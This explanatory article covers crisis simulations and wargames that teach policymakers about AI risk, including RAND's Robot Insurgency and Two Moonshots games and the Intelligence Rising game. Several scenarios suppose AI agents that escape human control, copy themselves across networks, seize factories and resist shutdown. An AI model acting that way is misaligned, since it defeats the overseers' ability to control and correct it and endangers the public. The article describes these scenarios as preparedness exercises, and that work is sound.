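# Crisis simulations and virtual wargames for explaining emerging-technology risks to policymakers

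## What is a crisis simulation, and why use one to explain a new technology?

A crisis simulation is an exercise in which people play decision-makers in an invented emergency, choose what to do, and then deal with the results. Armies have trained officers this way since the early nineteenth century. Think tanks, universities and governments now apply the method to emerging technologies, particularly advanced AI. The players include officials, legislators and technical experts.

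In one such game, about a dozen people sit around a table and play the senior members of the US National Security Council. A cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and similar reports are coming in from abroad. The players must advise the President without knowing who is responsible. If China did it, they want to get ahead of a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent has escaped human control, they want China's help to lock down networks quickly. They cannot easily do both. RAND, a US policy research organisation, ran this scenario four times in 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the players responded.

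The RAND game illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. It is a tabletop exercise, a crisis simulation that runs mainly as a guided discussion of a prepared scenario. It has two turns. Each turn is one round of briefing, discussion and decision, after which the scenario moves on. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, leads the players through the game. An inject is new information that the organisers give the players during the game, such as an intelligence report or a news item. In *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, staff in a "simulation cell" handle injects, while controllers use a master list of events to keep play within set bounds.

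Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. In the debrief after play, players compare what they did with what they would do in reality. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), calls its debrief a "hot wash" and holds it immediately after the exercise, asking whether the exercise met its objectives and what gaps need attention. The after-action report is the organisers' written account of what players decided, asked for and disagreed about.

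### Games, live exercises and models

Joint Publication 5-0, the US military's doctrine for joint planning, defines wargames as "representations of conflict or competition in a synthetic environment" where people "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the same wording in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023). GAO adds that a wargame, unlike a live military exercise, does not move real forces and equipment. Wargames are used to study human decisions, while computer modelling generally produces numbers.

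A model can estimate how fast malicious code spreads through a power grid, but whether a Treasury secretary would agree to close the banks in response is a matter of human judgment. The Center for Army Analysis, which runs wargames for the US Army, recommends gaming for the part of a problem that depends on such subjective and sometimes irrational choices.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. FEMA's "functional exercises" run in real time but usually simulate the movement of people and equipment instead of carrying it out. The Pentagon reserves "simulation" for running a model over time, whereas a crisis simulation depends on people's decisions. "Wargame" is used loosely too. GAO counts tabletop exercises as a structured kind of wargame, yet RAND wrote both turns of its scenario in advance, so its players respond more to a worsening script than to the effects of their own advice.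 On a strict reading, RAND's exercise arguably meets only half of the Joint Publication's definition.

Size doesn't define a wargame either. Some of the wargames GAO describes involve several people around a table for a few hours. Others take months to plan, and a Navy logistics game in May 2022 drew more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations.

### Rules or judgement: the Prussian Kriegsspiel

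Somebody has to decide whether a player's action works, and there are two basic ways to do it. Prussian officers in the nineteenth century argued about which one to use in a game called Kriegsspiel (literally "wargame"), and designers of AI games still have to choose between them.

Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian civil official, devised the game, and King Frederick William III sponsored its introduction into the army in 1812. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes how two teams sat in separate rooms and handed written orders to an umpire each turn. The umpire, usually a senior officer, applied the rules, could forbid unrealistic moves, and joined a discussion of the decisions afterwards. In 1824 Reisswitz's son, an army lieutenant, moved the game onto topographical maps and added dice. Printed tables gave the combat result for each throw, based on the type and number of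 troops, the firing distance and the terrain. The chief of the general staff, Karl von Müffling, declared it "training for war" rather than a game, and every regiment was ordered by royal decree to play it.

Many officers disliked it. Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, blames the complicated rules and slow adjudication, which kept such games unpopular until the 1870s. Some players also learned to win by exploiting the rules instead of using realistic tactics, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*.

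The sharpest critic was Jakob Meckel, a veteran of the Franco-Prussian War, who published his objections in 1873. If three red platoons attack two well-entrenched blue platoons and lose a third of their men crossing open ground, the traditional rules treat the sides as equal in number and give red a good chance of winning the fight at the trench. Meckel thought this absurd, because red's morale would crack long before it had lost a third of its strength. The error came from settling a whole attack with a single calculation. He proposed that the umpire reassess the attack after every stage and lower red's odds from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest" as its losses mounted. This was more realistic but required more dice and more tables. Schuurman concludes that Meckel almost certainly made the game slower, although he had complained that it was already too slow.

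In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, removed the dice, tables and detailed rules from the wargame. His umpire decided what happened and was supposed to justify the decision in the discussion afterwards. Verdy took the idea from staff rides, in which officers manoeuvred imaginary troops over real countryside, and he admitted that his own wargame club had been playing in a similar way for nearly 20 years. The older style became known as rigid Kriegsspiel and Verdy's as free Kriegsspiel. The modern terms come from these names. Rigid adjudication uses written rules or code to set the outcomes, while free adjudication relies on an umpire's judgement.

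Brynen (2020), in *Virtual paradox*, compares the case for rigid rules with the case for an umpire. A designer can base rigid rules on research and the known performance of weapons, but the rules will cover only the situations the designer anticipated. An umpire can rule on anything, but may be biased. Brynen gives the example of a wargame on emerging technologies in which one player defeated armed robotic vehicles by sending children with blankets and spray paint to blind their sensors. The umpire could judge that move on its merits, whereas a programmer would almost certainly not have included children or blankets as options.

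Verdy's contemporaries saw that free games needed very good umpires, and some authors thought that ordinary regiments, unlike the general staff, might do better with rules. This dependence on the umpire is a bigger problem in games about AI. A Prussian umpire might well have fought in the wars of 1866 and 1870, but no umpire has managed a government through an emergency caused by runaway AI agents, and nobody has performance tables for such an emergency. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, acknowledge that outcomes in their freest games depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of how the world works. They tried to compensate by keeping up with AI research and by asking players, in the debrief, to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions.

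Brynen places purely digital games at the most rigid end of the range, because a programmer fixes the permitted actions and their effects before anyone plays. But "virtual" is a broader term than "digital". It can mean only that the players are in different places, as when Pentagon organisations ran some wargames over classified networks during the COVID-19 pandemic. A discussion by video call with a human umpire is virtual in this sense, and it is as free as Verdy's games. "Virtual" can also mean that a program holds the map and computes the results, even if the players are all in one room. Or it can mean immersion, in which a headset or simulator surrounds the player with an artificial scene, as a flight simulator does for a pilot.

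### Learning from the players, or teaching them

GAO separates analytic wargames, which organisers run to gain insight into a problem, from educational ones, which they run to teach the players. The purpose affects how far the design can steer players. Organisers of an educational game usually have a lesson in mind and may steer players towards it, but doing so in an analytic game spoils the data.

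Organisers often claim both purposes for the same event, and the practice is old. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff from 1891 to 1906, used the same wargames to rehearse his war plans and to make sure that his senior commanders understood his strategic ideas. Avin and colleagues, who had tested their AI game at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, say they want both to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. The purposes overlap because the people whose judgement an analyst would most like to observe are largely the people an organiser would most like to teach, and a senior official is unlikely to make time for two separate events.

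The double purpose makes the results harder to interpret. Players in all four RAND runs wanted the government to be able to identify the source of an AI-enabled attack quickly. That may well be sound advice, but one would also expect players to give it in a scenario whose first turn withholds the attacker's identity.

### Why play through something that has not happened?

Policy analysts ordinarily use forecasts, which extrapolate from past cases, and models, which require knowing which variables matter and how they connect. Analysts have neither the cases nor the knowledge for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Smith and colleagues (2025) treat AGI as hypothetical and note that experts disagree even about what the term means. They consider a game useful in this situation, when analysts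 do not yet know the important factors or how they relate. The players' arguments show which facts a decision depends on, and the organisers can then study those facts.

According to the policy scholar Edward Parson, role-play suits a problem when key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, the range of available choices is unclear, and large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. Avin and colleagues take up these conditions. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong adds that large changes should be likely and that the decision-makers should be in conflict. An AI emergency involving rival states, private laboratories and half a dozen government departments fits these conditions rather well.

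Avin and colleagues cite some experimental support for simulations, from work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting the decisions that parties to a conflict will make. Experts and novices both did very badly when simply asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that took on the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to the real decisions, probably because one person, even an expert, cannot work through several conflicting sets of aims at once. The researchers could check these forecasts because the outcomes of the conflicts were known. A game about a future AI crisis cannot be checked this way, and Brynen warns that models of emerging technologies are tentative at best because people know so little about the technologies. That lack of knowledge is a reason to run the game, but it also limits what anyone should conclude from how the game ends, which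 is less useful than the questions players raise.

Smith and colleagues also think the effects of AGI could be so large, and are so uncertain in form, that the US government will probably make policy mainly in response to crises and incidents, rather than through laws and rules made in advance. If so, officials will make some of their most important decisions about AI in a hurry and with poor information, and practising such decisions is useful even if the practice scenario is wrong in its details. But this prediction could be wrong, and a government that legislated early would need the practice less.

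A game has to be justified against cheaper ways of explaining a technology, such as a briefing. A briefing conveys more facts per hour, and most games include one, but its listeners never have to commit to a decision. Verdy argued that gaming turned officers' knowledge that they should act independently into an ability to do so.

He had also tried the written scenario. In a work of 1873–74, he described an imaginary campaign, posed a problem, and asked readers to find their own solution before reading his. He acknowledged that they could simply read on. Schuurman suggests that this weakness may have led him to the interactive game he published in 1876. Players in a game can't read ahead to a solution, and they have to argue with colleagues who have different roles and aims.

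A technical demonstration has a clear advantage over crisis simulations and wargames because it shows real events instead of invented ones. A legislator who watches an AI system break into a test network has seen evidence that it can do so. But the demonstration covers only what the system can do today, not what ministries, companies and foreign governments would do next.

### Who plays AI games now

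RAND's players included current and former officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Legislators have also begun to play. Members of two US House committees took part in a closed-door wargame on AI-enabled cyberattacks in July 2026, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

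AI companies are also rehearsing for crises. On 9 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which an AI catastrophe leads to a public and political revolt. According to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, they expect the trigger to be a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. They assume that Democrats would then move fast to shut down AI, but would face two obstacles: the economy depends on AI construction, and freely downloadable models cannot be recalled. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

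OpenAI confirmed it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. What OpenAI describes could be a tabletop exercise, but Curi does not describe any roles, turns or adjudication, so some of this activity may be ordinary contingency planning.

The companies' purpose is clearer than their method. Curi reports that executives see no chance of passing regulation now but want to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a first disaster. Their planning therefore centres on educating members of Congress, which gives the companies a commercial stake in what those members learn.

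## How is a simulation designed for players who are not specialists?

Cabinet ministers, members of Congress and senior officials have little time, and most have no technical training in AI. A crisis simulation for them has to be short, and its decisions have to make sense to someone who doesn't know how an AI agent works. RAND designed its Infinite Potential series of tabletop exercises for such players. Each game takes two hours, requires no preparation and seats 10 to 16 players. In the series' Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles.

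Smith and colleagues patterned Robot Insurgency on "The Day After", a format RAND developed for problems unrelated to AI. RAND's analysts had used it to study nuclear proliferation before they applied it to attacks on information systems in the 1990s. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, they put senior national security officials and representatives of telecommunications and information-systems companies through an invented crisis that involved a major regional conflict. Like policymakers dealing with AI, those officials faced a technology with few precedents, and they needed help from the companies that ran it.

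The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, spent part of its simulation session on 8 April 2025 teaching players, whereas RAND's players go almost straight into the emergency. The session ran alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players first discussed the institute's research on AI risks and then took roles in a crisis at a leading AI laboratory, according to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

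### Choosing the purpose and the decision

The organisers first have to decide what they want from the players. RAND wanted to know what questions the players were trying to answer, what capabilities they wished the government had, and what response plans, or "playbooks", somebody should write in advance. People who know nothing about machine learning can supply all of this from their experience of government. They would be much less able to estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape human control, and RAND does not ask them to. Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

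This purpose also explains why the game is so short. Nobody knows which effects of AGI will matter most, so Smith and colleagues wanted to hear from many groups with different backgrounds rather than have one group study the problem in depth. A two-hour game with no advance reading is easy to repeat. But players don't leave with a worked-out plan, and an organiser who wants one will need more of their time.

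Players without technical training should face a decision like one they might have to make in their own jobs, and it should be hard for reasons they already understand. In the July 2026 wargame for members of two US House committees, players had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the private companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Defense One (2026), a news site that covers the US military. They also had to judge whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Legislators can debate these choices without knowing how malicious code spreads.

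The decision should also require the players to give something up. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a good example. RAND's European arm, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran Day After exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals use an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that built it, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage, a problem ministers will recognise. Without the public funding, the players could probably have agreed to restrict the model within a few minutes.

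### Roles and players

Robot Insurgency's players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a security crisis. RAND asks them for "light roleplay", which means they represent the interests and responsibilities of their position but may depart from them and need not imitate anyone who has held the job. This saves a great deal of explanation, because the Treasury player knows to worry about the banks and the defence player will think of the Taiwan Strait, so they can start arguing without a rulebook. In two of the four groups, current or former principals played roles they knew from direct experience.

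Everyone in that room is on the same side, and China and the AI agents appear only in the briefings. The Institute for Security and Technology instead had some players represent China, while others played the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the State Department. This lets an adversary respond to what the Americans do, but the organisers then need players who can represent Chinese decision-making with some credibility. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a custom AI agent to play China in the tabletop exercise of 21 July 2026 that its *Red Kraken* describes. A bipartisan group from the two House committees played the United States.

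Legislators do not fit easily into a National Security Council game. Members of Congress do not order military forces to move, so a game about that decision has them practising the executive's job. They may still learn what a president would need from them, but to rehearse their own decisions they would need a scenario about, say, emergency legislation or funding. Some groups in RAND's Infinite Potential play no characters and discuss the scenario from their own experience, which is a simpler arrangement for people who do not fit a government role.

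Organisers also have to recruit suitable players. Smith and colleagues started with current and former officials whose latest office had dealt significantly with AI policy. They then added agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people suggested by RAND's AI policy experts. They deliberately mixed technical and non-technical policymakers, since both would probably make policy in a real crisis. Because this method selects officials who already care about AI, it will miss sceptical or indifferent ministers, who may need the game more.

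Seniority also affects scheduling. RAND scheduled a game only when it was confident of at least ten players with varied professional backgrounds. Its participant table for the four Robot Insurgency runs lists 50 people. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them principals and ten staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Eleven of the officials made up the entire fourth group, while the first and third groups together had three officials among 26 players.

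The report's text does not quite match these figures. It describes two groups with current or former principals in familiar roles and two that mixed former principals with analysts, which implies that every group had at least one principal. The table shows none in the third group, where nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The mismatch is small, but anyone who reads the findings as the views of senior officials should know that two-thirds of all the players were analysts.

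### Writing the scenario

A scenario for busy people must need little explanation. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics, technology and foreign relations are much as they are today, except where the scenario specifies a change. Players therefore have to learn only those changes. Robot Insurgency, first run in spring 2025, was set even closer to the present, in late 2025 or early 2026.

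Each scenario also has to present both an acute crisis and a step toward a future that AI has transformed. In Robot Insurgency, the crisis comes first, and the players do not hear who is responsible for it.

RAND leaves out the attacker's identity partly so that one scenario can cover two risks its researchers considered related: cyberattacks that a state carries out with AI, and AI agents that act on their own. Players also have to show how much their advice depends on who the attacker is. If the briefing had named the AI agents at the start, nobody would have discussed how to deter China, and the conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it would not have emerged.

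The order of the turns probably helps non-specialists too. Officials are used to asking which foreign government is behind an attack, so the first turn gives them a problem they know how to discuss. The unfamiliar problem comes in the second turn, set a week later, when the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players revisit their first recommendations and decide what to do now.

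A good second turn changes the problem instead of just adding casualties. In the European exercises, officials spent the first turn deciding how to deal with FlowGPT's developer, over which the government had some influence. The second turn introduced a competing model that was just as capable, had few safety limits and was "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run it, so pressure on a single company was now of little use. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn similarly undermines players who spent the first preparing to confront China, because containing the agents requires China's help.

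### Rationing the technical detail

In each turn of a RAND game, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on what has happened and answers their questions. The players get no reading beforehand, so the briefing has to include every technical fact they need. For Robot Insurgency, the expert has to explain that AI agents can copy themselves across networks and control physical machines, but can leave out how a language model is trained because none of the players' options depend on it.

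The briefing should leave out some technical facts that bear on the decision, because real officials would not have them either. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company claims that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. If an expert had answered those questions in the briefing, players would have had little left to decide. The European organisers likewise gave the government no reliable way to assess FlowGPT except through the developer, which had an interest in the result.

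It is harder to decide which terms to define for players. In Two Moonshots, players' views on how much time the government had to act depended on what each of them meant by "AGI". This disagreement was useful because it showed why they recommended different things, and real officials would also disagree about the word. It makes more sense for an organiser to supply a definition when the game is about something else and a dispute over terms would only use up time.

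The Institute for Security and Technology's longer introduction covered malicious use, failures of AI systems and cybersecurity. An introduction like this gives newcomers a vocabulary and lets them ask better questions once the crisis starts. But it also tells them what the organisers are worried about, so if players then raise the same worries, it is hard to tell whether they reached them independently. This is mainly a problem when the game is meant to collect opinions rather than to teach.

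### Preparing the options and injects

RAND's team writes options in advance, and the players' fictional staffs present them during the game. The players discuss the options and recommend a course of action to the President. Real principals' staffs normally draft options for them too. The format also suits people with no technical background. A former ambassador may have firm views on whether to isolate a set of data centres, but might never have thought of proposing it.

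Players given a menu of options may simply pick from it, so that the organisers learn only what they wrote themselves. This doesn't seem to have happened in Robot Insurgency, at least in the second turn. Players unsure how to attack the AI agents came up with a range of measures, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Smith and colleagues still want more carefully developed courses of action for later runs. They also suggest giving players a complete playbook to criticise, which would take more work than choosing between options but less than writing a plan.

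Injects should be limited too. The intelligence reports and public information in the first turn, and the update in the second, are about as much new material as a group can absorb in two hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's busier scenario opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. This is closer to a real crisis, in which several things go wrong at once, but non-specialists need each new technical development explained, which leaves less time for decisions.

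### Testing and running the game

An organiser can't ask a deputy secretary to sit through a rehearsal, but junior colleagues can stand in. The rehearsal shows whether the briefing is clear, how long it takes, and whether the group disagrees about anything. If everyone chooses the same option in five minutes, the scenario needs a harder choice. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and courses of action in Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is sensible for a game meant to provoke ideas, but it means the four groups did not play exactly the same game, so differences between them could come from the revisions as well as from the players.

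Fourteen players sharing two hours would have less than nine minutes each to speak, even if there were no briefings. The facilitator therefore has to draw out the quiet players and stop the talkative ones, who may include people used to chairing meetings. It helps if the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs Principals Committee meetings and so has good reason to interrupt a cabinet secretary and ask for a recommendation.

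Politicians also need to be able to say foolish things without the press reporting them. At the House wargame, the organisers asked reporters to leave after the opening remarks so that members and staff could speak more candidly. As a result, outsiders have to rely on the organisers' account of what happened.

RAND's format has very little adjudication. RAND scripts the second turn in advance, so nobody rules on whether a shutdown works or whether China accepts an offer of cooperation. In a matrix game, the group would judge each action's chance of success. Without that step, RAND's game needs almost no rules, which suits busy players, but they can recommend an unworkable policy without learning that it would fail.

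A dedicated notetaker records the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players mention or that their discussion implies. If players keep asking which power stations are most exposed, for example, the notetaker may record a need for a list of vulnerable infrastructure, even if nobody asked for one. These notes capture more than a transcript of explicit requests would, but they depend on the notetaker's interpretation.

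### The debrief and working backwards

At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first responses in light of what they now know. Some groups then do an exercise RAND calls backcasting. They start from the disaster and work backwards to what the government could have done earlier to prevent it or limit the damage.

Robot Insurgency's players work back from a future they want to avoid, whereas backcasting usually starts from a hopeful one. Proceedings from RAND (2025) on a June 2024 workshop about AI describe it as a method in which people imagine living in a future they want and explain how they got there. The workshop, which RAND organised with the Long Run Institute, combined backcasting with lessons from history.

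Players work backwards because a crisis leaves few good choices. Many players concluded that an AI agent as widespread as the one in the second turn might be nearly impossible to stop, and that preparation would decide the outcome. Working backwards turns that conclusion into proposals that officials can take back to the office. It also lets players criticise their own emergency measures. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines. But in two runs that included backcasting, players considered what it would mean to install shutdown switches in large numbers of networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

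### The after-action report and what the four runs found

After the runs, RAND analysts who watched the games compare their notes and write a short after-action report. They turn each disputed question into a suggestion for research or intelligence collection, and each missing capability or playbook into something the government might fund. Senior readers can use this format quickly, but the report gives less detail about how individual groups reached their views, and its findings do not separate what officials said from what analysts said.

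In the first turn, players asked for better attribution and also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These "no-regret" options are arguably more useful to a government than the call for better attribution, because the government could start on them before knowing who was responsible.

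Players moved towards more aggressive and disruptive measures because they feared further attacks. All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of connected machines. Players wanted to know which systems they could switch off separately, but they did not know what infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They also wanted estimates of the economic and social damage their own emergency measures would cause. Officials could start filling these gaps in ordinary administrative knowledge without settling any argument about AGI.

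In the second turn, every group wanted both a counterattack and international cooperation, including a private channel to China set up before any crisis. In each run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and wanted plans to keep defensive AI research going during an attack. Others asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly on computer networks, and for some understanding of its motives so they could try to communicate with it.

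Two groups discussed the public at length but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck the systems needed for recovery.

Without an umpire, players can overlook obstacles to their plans. All four groups recommended second-turn responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this coordination. An umpire could have told the other three groups that their communications were failing.

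### How the other scenarios compare

RAND has used the same basic format for very different crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the game ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

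| Game | Crisis | A choice that divided or troubled players | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | China launches an AGI programme; a US company then claims to have reached AGI | Race China, or seek an understanding with it | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | An unexplained cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Confront China, or cooperate with it | 4, with 50 players |
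| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | An AI-generated virus escapes, and others seek similar weapons | Restrict AI models, or concentrate on dangerous groups | 10, with 119 players |
| European exercises (Shamir and colleagues) | Criminals exploit a state-backed model; an open-weight rival then appears | Act against a company the state has funded, or protect it | 3, with 15–20 players each |

Two Moonshots produced the clearest division over values. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up American work. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some options included giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also tended to believe that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting lead, so they were prepared to bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried more about the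 safety of humanity were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

Viral Uplift's players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them altogether, but they ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. It would also help against a natural outbreak and, like the no-regret options in Robot Insurgency, does not depend on settling that disagreement first.

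The European officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they lost time debating the more basic question of what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. They also disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They were more practical about public communication than the Robot Insurgency groups, and preferred giving specific advice to the people most at risk over issuing a general warning or saying nothing.

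Players in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises all wanted their governments to be able to assess advanced AI without relying entirely on the companies that build it. Their agreement across different countries and crises is some evidence that governments need this ability. But all three scenarios give players no independent assessments of AI, so the agreement may come as much from the shared design as from the players' judgement.

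The series has since moved beyond national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

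In October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 or 14 people per two-hour game. He named another scenario, Cyber Surprise, among those that RAND would report on next. The total has since grown considerably, and RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* gives it as "hundreds". The after-action reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the economic scenarios cover 46 of those runs.

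## What does a fully built game add, and what does it cost?

In a RAND game, what players recommend in the first turn cannot change the second. For decisions to have consequences, designers have to write rules for money, research, conflict and negotiation, then run the game enough times to find out whether the rules work. The result is a fully built game, a simulation with tested rules, components or software that its makers intend to run many times.

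Intelligence Rising, a well-documented example, grew out of the AI role-play that Avin and colleagues developed. Avin started the project at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Players lead governments and technology companies competing to develop "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A standard session takes about four hours and has 4 to 12 players, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

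### How Intelligence Rising works

The four teams are usually the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, names the companies as Alphabet and Tencent, though some games have used Microsoft or Baidu. In an early version, Avin and colleagues gave each government a president and a defence chief, and each company a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Players sometimes formed alliances across teams, for example between the heads of the two laboratories.

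*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the later rules. Each turn represents two years, and in it each team makes two kinds of decision. It chooses up to two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. Teams commit before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the decisions together. The limit on policy actions forces players to set priorities. A US team that uses both actions to try to win the next election has none left for regulating AI.

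Teams can keep a policy action or research project secret, and the facilitator then resolves it privately. In one example from a preprint of the study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese government secretly hacks Alphabet and copies its research. In another, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues advancing it in secret.

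Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others. In the early version, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it assigned to a project, so a company that poached researchers had a better chance of success. The later tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, teams can build radically transformative AI. New AI products also produce "concerns", which are harmful side effects the designers have defined in advance. Players can use their actions to reduce these concerns.

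The game tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. A separate score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10. The facilitator uses these numbers, often with dice, to help decide whether an action works, but players can propose anything, so the facilitator's judgement still matters a great deal. The game therefore combines rigid and free adjudication. If the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra check to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge.

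The ending also depends on dice. A team that deploys radically transformative AI must roll to determine whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending for everyone.

### From free-form exercise to finished game

In 2017, while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, Avin took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. CSER says it "did not end well". Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher developed the idea over the next two years. CSER dates the game's development from 2018, when it was still free-form. Players could take the part of almost any powerful actor and do whatever they liked, and an expert facilitator decided what happened.

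This made the games varied, but Avin and colleagues struggled to identify patterns across them. In September 2019, they and other collaborators held a five-day design workshop in Oxford, where they produced the first structured tabletop version. A second workshop followed in February 2020. The team then moved online because of the pandemic, began testing an internet version in April 2020, and worked on it for about another year and a half. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players viewing the digital materials on laptops or phones.

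Testing exposed at least one serious problem. In the first structured games, the number of possible research projects grew so quickly that players felt overwhelmed. Some chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and others fixed on one distant technology. The designers later simplified the research tree to its two lanes. They also wrote down how each team could win and how everyone could lose, and added a way to track computing power after a participant asked for it. An organiser who runs a scenario only once may notice such faults but can't fix them for a later run.

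CSER lists five versions for different audiences: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a free-form game for large groups, and another for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The two free-form versions show that the designers did not regard the structured game as a replacement for what came before. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the project since 2022. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research into how governments might regulate advanced AI.

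### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. The evidence from these games is mostly the three facilitators' recollections, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected in a structured way. The team encouraged facilitators to complete a form after each game, describing the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes such as espionage and agreements between states, but they did so for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

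Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from the games they had run. The facilitators separately listed what they thought policymakers needed to know, which storylines kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. They then met to group their answers. The recurring storylines fell into twelve groups, several of which concern races, broken agreements, theft and sudden crises.

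Races between companies almost always developed when research was public. Companies spent much time telling both governments how important AI safety was, but those close to the final technology usually ignored safety until late or tried to get governments to pay for it. In quite a few games, the second-place side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Facilitators explicitly offered the leading team a chance to delay deployment in almost every game, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of the players already knew about the risks. Some groups paused development before anyone reached the final technology, and their games often ended better.

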